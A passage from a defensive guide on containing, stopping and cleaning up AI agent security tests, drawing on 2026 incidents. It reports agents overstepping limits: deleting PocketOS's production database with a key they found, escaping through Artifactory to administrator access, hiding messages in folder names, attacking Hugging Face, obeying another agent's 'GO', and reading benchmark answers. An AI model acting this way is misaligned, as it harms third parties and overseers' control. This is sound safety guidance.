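| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
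|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga that compensates after a failure | 400 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |
| Checkpoints that restore the agent's saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix with email correctly classed | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Atomix had no failures in 500 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.74%, at 95% confidence. The failure count leaves out emails that a provider sent before Atomix recorded the call. Two other methods also had no failures, but only after the researchers wrote extra code to make them hold email.

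The 300 wrong emails are the most useful result for testers. The same software failed in 60% of trials because someone had put email in the wrong class. A team that copies its classes from a tool maker's labels could make this mistake without noticing.

Atomix did less well when the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated customer-service tasks for an online retailer. It finished 57% of the tasks without leaving anything to clean up. Checkpoints did so for 53%, which is no real difference with only 30 tasks each, and the other methods for between 0% and 7%. Atomix lets reversible actions happen first and undoes them later, so testers who rely on it should still expect some effects to clean up.

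Trofimov and Novikov reviewed six such systems against a list of eight ways outside effects can go wrong. None covered the whole list, and none could control how outsiders react to an effect they have seen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

### The agent's memory

An agent may keep notes between conversations, separate from the customer database. Suppose a tester's message leads the shop's agent to save a note that customers who mention a certain code get a refund without an order. Even if the shop restores every customer record, the agent may still follow this instruction. Copies of the instruction may also survive in summaries of old conversations or in the index the agent uses to search them.

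Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem. The agent loses its record of having issued a refund, reads the customer's request again, and issues another. In the Atomix experiment, the agent sent 200 wrong emails under checkpointing for a similar reason, because it repeated calls that had already taken effect.

The simplest solution is to give the agent a separate memory for the test and delete it afterwards. If the agent has to use its normal memory, the shop should save the memory and the relevant records at the same time. It should also keep a list of completed refunds, emails and bookings separate from both, and have its software check that list before acting again. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each side effect to the memory entries that led to it, so that anyone who finds a bad entry can find what it caused.

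After clearing the memory, testers can send the code again with all tool calls on hold. If the agent still requests a refund, part of the planted instruction remains.

### Why backups must be out of the agent's reach

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent accidentally deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. This happened during normal use, not a security test. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment.

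*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account. Crane had an obvious grievance, but Railway, which hosted the database, confirms the deletion in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which also shows the single command that caused it.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent decided to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't prompt for confirmation.

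PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the database, so the command deleted both. Crane says the newest backup he could recover was three months old. According to its documentation, Railway offered daily, weekly and monthly backups and kept the monthly ones for 89 days. Keeping backups longer wouldn't have helped, because one command could delete every copy in the volume.

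Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. PocketOS could have easily reversed the same deletion if a person had made it on the website. Railway has since extended the delay to more deletions.

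The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. The key's permissions and the location of the backups explain the damage well enough.

The shop should store its backups in a separate account and keep that account's keys off any machine the agent can read. Leaving the key out of the agent's settings isn't enough, because the PocketOS agent found its key by searching. Deleting a backup should also require a second person or a waiting period.

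Before a live test, the shop can check this in a copy of its system by trying to delete a spare backup with every key the agent can reach. It should also restore one backup to a separate machine and confirm that the records are complete. If a key can delete the backup, or the restored records have gaps, the shop should fix the problem before the agent starts.

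## How is a test contained, stopped and cleared up?

Containment means setting technical limits, outside the model, on what an agent can reach during a test, such as keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. These limits have to hold even if the agent tries to get around them. Some effects may still get through, so the testers also need a quick way to stop the agent and a record of what it did.

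### Why an instruction in the prompt isn't a boundary

Testers can't rely on the agent's instructions to keep a prompt injection test safe, because the test tries to make the agent ignore them. An instruction can make an action less likely but not impossible, since the model may follow text in a customer's message instead. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the agent never to refund more than $50, and a planted message gets it to request $200. The refund tool will pay the $200 unless other software rejects the request.

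Other agents can also override an instruction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on their message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

Instructions are still worth writing. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. Some risk would remain in a large test. If attacks fell from 10% of runs to 0.1%, testers should still expect one attack in 1,000 runs.

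Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network connections in every prompt. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the second sentence is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, while the first still forbids the model to use the connection.

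### Limits enforced outside the model

The network is usually the most important place to set limits. Software outside the agent's machine blocks every connection except those to destinations on a short list, called an allowlist. For a copy of the shop's system, the list might contain the model provider, a test mail server, and the test interfaces of the payment provider and the carrier.

Any destination an agent is allowed to reach can give it a way out of the test environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model by Frontier Security, a US testing firm. The test's allowlist, intended for package maintenance, blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers instead of solving the task.

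OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory, the package service they were allowed to use. In early July, OpenAI restricted the kinds of requests that agents could send to the service, but the agents then passed messages in folder names. Testers should check whether each permitted service can fetch other web pages for the agent, publish what the agent sends, or store text that another agent can read. If the agent needs software packages, testers can copy them in advance into a read-only store with no internet connection.

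Test credentials should also expire quickly, for example after 15 minutes, so that any credential the agent leaks or copy the testers overlook soon stops working. Software outside the agent's machine can issue new ones while the test continues, but the agent must not be able to renew its own. On 26 June, one of OpenAI's agents used an ordinary credential to get a refresh token, a code for obtaining new credentials, and then exploited a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator access.

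Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential. It's better to give each run its own, so that staff can see which run made a request and cut that run off without affecting the others.

Anthropic asks testers to keep its API keys outside the test environment. They can do this with a relay program that adds the key to each request after it leaves the agent's machine. The agent then can't steal the key, but it can still misuse it by sending requests through the relay.

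Testers also need quotas on agents' actions, enforced on the tool's server so that they cover every agent and survive a restart. If two agents each count their own refunds against a limit of ten, they can issue 20 between them. The server should deduct each refund from the quota before sending it to the payment provider. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together when only one refund is left, both could go through. If the provider's reply gets lost, the refund should stay deducted until someone has checked whether it went out.

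Testers can use reserved domain names to avoid collisions with real domains. In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, reserved several domain endings, including .test and .example. Nobody can register a public domain with either ending, so a fictional carrier at "northfield-parcels.test" can't share a domain with a real one, and an invented customer's .example email address can't belong to a real person. Public mail servers can't deliver to such an address, so the test needs its own mail server.

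These endings may reveal to a model that it is in a test. For a more realistic name, testers can register an ordinary domain and keep it for as long as anyone might reuse the test material. Even with a reserved domain, a fictional company can share a real company's name. A model with a search engine may look up that name, as Gemini did, so testers still need to block the connection.

### Checking the environment before the start

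Someone has to test the limits from inside the environment, because the documents show only what its builders intended. This person should work from the same kind of machine as the agent, with the same user account and credentials, and try to:

- open an outside website by its name and by its numerical address
- look up an outside domain, since a lookup can carry data out even if the website is blocked
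- contact a server that the testers own elsewhere, while a colleague watches for incoming requests
- make each permitted service fetch an outside page or store a message for another agent
- read a harmless record from each supplier's live service with every credential in the environment
- exceed each quota.

All these attempts should fail. The colleague is needed because a firewall may let a request out and block only the reply, which from inside the environment looks like a failed connection. The person should also confirm that the permitted connections work, because an environment with a broken network would otherwise pass the check.

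Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test examine its own sandbox, the isolated computing environment where it runs. The model first reads the configuration to look for weaknesses, then tries to escape. It must stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the exercise, which has no internet access and ideally runs inside a second sandbox. The shop can probably skip this test for a support agent that can't run code, but should ask for it if hiring an automated attacker.

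Testers should also check that the agent can complete its task, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in ExploitGym, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The shop could have a similar problem if its test mail server fails and the agent looks for another way to reach a customer.

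The client and the supplier should each write down which connections they believe are open, without seeing the other's answer. They can then compare both lists with what the check found, and each sign and date the result. If one party fills in a form and the other only signs it, a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular could go unnoticed. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped reveal that problem sooner.

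People may skip this check when they are short of time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. The check should therefore run automatically before every test, and the test should not start if the check fails.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the environment is sealed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too, but its agents combined previously unknown flaws.

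### What changed after the 2026 incidents?

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of measures they had at least partly put in place. AISI and Irregular described some immediate steps, but several of their longer-term measures were still plans.

| Organization | Containment | Monitoring and stopping | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; no internet by default in cyber evaluations, including partners' | Software that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person | Agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents |
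| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes and more barriers between risky work and the internet | Monitoring of models' written reasoning, with alerts to researchers and security staff | CrowdStrike validated key findings; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior |
| Irregular | Plans to document each setup with clients and recheck fictional names before each run | More manual review of models' actions; an internal team to challenge its assumptions | None named |
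| AISI | Building detailed network controls for its cyber ranges; internet access now needs a justification | Introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | METR review planned |

OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on scope, credentials, stop conditions and incident notices with outside testers.

Most of the evidence that the new monitors work comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic tested its live monitors on the old incidents and found they caught the behavior reliably. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both companies already knew what had happened when they ran these tests, so their monitors may do worse against a new kind of escape.

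Anthropic also found that a different set of monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed Claude Mythos 5's upload to PyPI. The model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Testers should therefore also monitor network connections and suppliers' records, which don't depend on the model's explanation.

The outside reviews mostly cover what went wrong, not whether the fixes work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which preceded its new controls. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

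Irregular's account gives outsiders little to check. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward criticizes it for giving no dates, no named owners for the fixes, and no criteria for verifying them. He adds that rechecking domain names before each run would directly address only those that became a problem after Irregular designed the evaluation. Irregular partly blames human oversight for the failure to spot the real domain. A reserved domain would have prevented the collision whether the problem arose later or was missed during design.

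The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. An outside reviewer could check whether that has changed by staging a harmless escape attempt without warning the staff on duty. A shop that hires a testing company could ask to run the same check.

### Does tight containment spoil the test?

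Containment can hide the behavior that testers want to measure. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without access may miss what a model could help attackers do. AISI gave its agents access for a similar reason. An agent whose connection is blocked may also give up before it does anything harmful.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by counting blocked attempts as findings and returning realistic replies so that attacks continue. If the agent needs the web, testers can give it saved copies of relevant pages. These copies won't include everything an attacker could find, so the test may still underestimate the danger. Testers should report that uncertainty rather than reduce it by risking harm to people who haven't agreed to take part.

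Loose containment can spoil a test too. Once Kimi K3 could read the answers on GitHub, its results no longer showed how well it could solve the task.

If a question can't be answered without the internet, Anthropic's rule for its partners is sensible. Before allowing access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

### Stopping the test

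A stop condition such as "suspicious activity" won't work for a hacking test, because existing monitors flag most of the attacks that the model is allowed to make, as Irregular explains. Irregular's incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a person reading the logs could easily miss them. The shop could stop its test whenever:

- a connection reaches an address that isn't on the list
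- a tool call affects an account outside the test
- the agent uses a credential that the testers didn't issue
- the total for refunds, emails or bookings reaches its cap
- a supplier's records show an action that is missing from the test log
- the log or the monitor stops working
- someone outside the test reports a strange message or booking.

Anyone watching the test, including the carrier's dispatch manager, should be able to stop it without first proving that something is wrong. Restarting it should require approval from a named person who has confirmed that the team found and fixed the cause. OpenAI, which missed warnings in June and July, says it is now setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

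The response also has to be fast. If the stop takes t seconds to work, an agent that takes r actions a second can take r × t more actions. At two actions a second, a 60-second delay allows one agent 120 more actions and ten agents 1,200. If all 120 actions were $200 refunds, they would cost $24,000, so the quotas have to limit the loss until the stop takes effect.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent taking two actions a second could take 3,600 in that time. The shop's software should pause the agent immediately and let people investigate afterwards, since a false alarm would waste only some testing time.

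Ending the agent's process isn't enough. The agent may have left emails in a queue, scheduled a booking for the next morning, or started another agent. The team should:

1. Block all outgoing calls in the software between the agents and their tools.
2. Revoke the test credentials at each supplier.
3. Cancel queued messages, automatic retries and scheduled tasks.
4. End every agent process, including any that the agents started themselves.
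5. Watch the suppliers' records until no new actions appear.

The team has to revoke credentials because an agent may have copied them to another machine. Some services check only a credential's signature and expiry time, so a revoked credential may keep working until it expires, which is another reason to make credentials short-lived. Staff need a separate credential, which the agent never receives, so they can still cancel bookings and read records.

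OpenAI's response shows how much an agent can leave behind. Early on 20 July, staff ended six groups of programs that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

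The team should rehearse stopping the test before the first attack, because the plan may depend on a password that nobody has or a phone that nobody answers. The rehearsal can take place in a copy of the shop's system, where the agent keeps editing a fake record while an email waits in a queue and a second agent runs. Someone then triggers a stop condition without warning the person on duty.

The response time runs from the trigger to the last effect in the suppliers' records. If it is four minutes instead of one, an agent that takes two actions a second could take 480 actions after the trigger. The team should then speed up the stop, lower the quotas or slow down the agent.

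### Clearing up afterwards

The team needs a ledger that matches every tool call to its effect. Software outside the agent's control should create an entry before each call goes out and add the supplier's reply when it arrives. Each entry should identify the run, the time, the credential and the supplier's reference number. At the end of the test, the team compares the ledger with the suppliers' own records.

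| Call in the ledger | Supplier's record | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| $1 refund to a test account | One $1 refund | Offsets the refund and checks both accounts |
| Courier booking with no reply | One active booking | Cancels it and asks the dispatcher to confirm |
| One email to a test mailbox | Two deliveries | Deletes both and finds out why the software sent two |
| No entry | A changed customer address | Restores the address, tells the customer, and investigates how the change bypassed the ledger |

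An effect with no matching call is the most serious discrepancy, because the agent may have taken other actions that nobody recorded. Whenever one person reverses an effect, another should check the result in the supplier's records. Refunds may need another check a few days later, after the banks have settled them.

Before deleting anything, the team should copy the logs, the agent's memory and its configuration to storage that the agent can't reach. OpenAI's staff had preserved files from an outside account, and credentials in those files helped them link the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack. If they had deleted the files instead, they might have missed the connection.

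Preserved logs may contain customers' details and working passwords, so the team should restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as model transcripts.

The team can then remove the test accounts, credentials and planted content. It should do this after every run, because the next agent may find anything left behind. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create new administrator credentials. In such a case, staff have to replace the signing key as well as revoke the credentials.

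Testers can include a unique phrase in each piece of planted content, then search for that phrase in customer records, mailboxes, the agent's memory and backups. The search will miss reworded copies, so they still need to retry the original trigger with all tool calls on hold.

### Telling people outside the test

If the shop's test reaches an outsider, the testers should tell the shop immediately, and the shop should normally notify the outsider. Customers and the carrier already know the shop, and it can check what happened in its own records. In a laboratory's test, the contract should say who notifies outsiders. If the testers can't identify everyone affected, a platform may have to help, as GitHub did after AISI's runs.

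A notice is still needed after the harmful item has been removed. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic notified the PyPI team and gave it technical details of the activity.

A notice should contain:

- the sender's name and a way to confirm that the message is genuine
- what the agent did, when, and to which accounts
- any data or passwords that it saw, copied or changed
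- what the sender has already stopped or reversed
- what the recipient should do now
- what the sender doesn't know yet, and when it will write again
- a person to contact.

A company will also need booking numbers, network addresses or file names so it can search its own logs. A notice about an earlier strange email can look like phishing, so recipients should be able to check that it is real through a phone number or website they already know, not through a link in the notice.

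A notice to a customer can be short:

> On 4 March at 2:15 p.m., our support system sent you an email saying that we had canceled your order. This was a mistake during a security test of our AI agent. Your order will arrive as planned, and you don't need to do anything. You can check that this message is genuine by calling the number on your order confirmation and asking for Maria Lopez. We are still finding out why the email reached you and will write again by Friday.

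The shop should send the notice before it finishes investigating and include only confirmed facts. Any notice required by law may need more detail. If an affected company doesn't reply, the shop can contact the company's hosting provider or the national cybersecurity center.
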